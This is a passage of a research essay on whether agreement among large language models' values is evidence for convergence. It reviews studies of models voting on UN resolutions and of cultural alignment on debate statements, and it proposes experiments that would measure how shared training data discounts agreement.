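Shared inputs don't reduce the weight of disagreement, so studies in which models differ deserve more attention than their number suggests. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 contested resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. Each model had to support each resolution, oppose it or abstain, without representing any country. The table shows their support for all the resolutions and for the 2,104 that the United States opposed and China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported.

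| Model | Supported, all resolutions | Supported, where the US opposed and China and Russia supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemini | 88.5% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% |

Chupilkin used a method from political science that places voters on a line according to how they vote on the resolutions that best separate countries. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, was the outlier. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, it was closest in this century to France, not China, while the three American models were closest to Russia. All four models were furthest from the United States.

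Disagreement between models is weaker evidence against convergence if regulations forced it. DeepSeek opposed 997 resolutions that China had supported, so Chinese regulations requiring it to repeat Beijing's positions don't explain its disagreement with American models.

A difference in answering habits is more plausible. These resolutions often combine a popular aim, such as ending rural poverty, with disputed commitments. One model may approve the text for its aim, while another with similar values rejects it for a detail. All four models supported a resolution on the right to food, however. If such habits force disagreement on half of all questions, disagreement in the earlier example would have probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.9 if it is false. It would then lower the probability of the hypothesis from 0.30 to 0.22, instead of to 0.10.

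Chupilkin used one English prompt and collected one answer per resolution. Random variation is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap in support over 5,555 resolutions, but a differently worded prompt might shrink it. Testing rejected proposals would help show whether a model approves of almost any official text, because such a model should support those too.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) reports differences between American and Chinese models that seem to follow national lines. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 in English, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5 in Chinese, whether they agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". The statements related to six cultural dimensions defined by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, including acceptance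 of unequal power and individualism. On all six, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as people in the two countries.

That comparison used only statements on which the two groups had answered differently, so a gap was almost guaranteed. Its direction is still informative. All six directions would be right by chance one time in 64 if the dimensions were independent, but they aren't, because some statements count towards more than one dimension.

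The national pattern mostly disappears when all the statements are included. DeepSeek, for example, was about as opposed to unequal power as Llama. Averaged over the six dimensions, on a scale from −2 to 2, the published scores of the two American models differed by 0.48 and those of the two Chinese models by 0.40. Pairs from different countries differed by 0.31 on average, and the closest pair was Llama and DeepSeek, at 0.12. The study is therefore better evidence of differences between individual models than of differences between the two countries' models.

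Convergence hypotheses don't gain much from this, however. GPT and Llama come from the same country and presumably share a lot of training text, so their disagreement counts against convergence as much as a disagreement between GPT and Qwen would. The measurement has problems too. The four models being tested also decided which dimension each statement belonged to and what agreeing with it meant. People checked a sample of those labels, but no Chinese speaker checked the machine-translated statements.

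### Experiments that would measure the discount

The most direct way to estimate *c* is to cross training methods with training contents. Researchers could take copies of one base model and train them with either DPO or GRPO, using preferences from either of two groups of people with different values. They would train several copies under each combination and measure how often pairs of models agree. Suppose that the results were as follows:

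| | Same content | Different content |
|---|---|---|
| Same method | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Different method | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Suppose that pairs of models agree on 52% of questions when they share neither method nor content, 86% when they share only content, and 55% when they share only a method. The correction for expected agreement then gives *c* = (0.86 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.71, for content and (0.55 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.06, for method. In this example, sharing content would remove most of the weight of agreement, and sharing a method would remove much less.

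The same calculation works for the proposed experiment with three pairs of models, pretrained on the same documents, on different documents from the same culture, or on documents from separate cultures. With the invented agreement rates of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.55, *c* would be 0.17 for sharing the exact documents and 0.73 for sharing a culture. The researchers would have to remove near-duplicates and text written by other models, or the collections would not really be separate. Pretraining is expensive, so they would probably have to use small models and check whether the estimates change with size.

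Capable models may be growing more alike in general, so comparing a company's models from before and after an alleged distillation campaign needs a further correction. Researchers can subtract the change in similarity to a model that was not a teacher. If a Chinese model's similarity to Claude rose by 0.15 after the alleged campaign and its similarity to Gemini, which was not a teacher, rose by 0.05, only the remaining 0.10 would be evidence of training on Claude's answers.

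Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two members of a small panel of judges could raise its effective size by 25% to 56% without lowering its accuracy. The replacements were individually less accurate but made different errors. Researchers surveying models' values might similarly learn more from an unusual model trained on separate text than from another leading assistant.

The most useful questions for testing the reasoning hypothesis are ones where it predicts a different answer than the shared data does. For example, many people would give more to save one named child than several anonymous ones. If human writing reflects this preference, a model that absorbs its values from text should share it. A defender of the reasoning hypothesis might predict that capable models will reject the preference after considering the arguments. If Chinese and American models both rejected it,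 shared text that favours the named child could not have caused their agreement.

In the Bayesian example, content that pushes towards the opposite answer does not reduce the likelihood ratio. With *c* = 0.7, both models would give the predicted answer with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if the hypothesis were true and at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 if it were false, so the ratio is still at least 4. But philosophers' essays or a company's example answers might also have taught the models to ignore whether a victim has a name. Researchers would therefore need models with public training data to check which answer the data favours at every stage. The defender would also have to commit to a prediction before seeing the models' answers.
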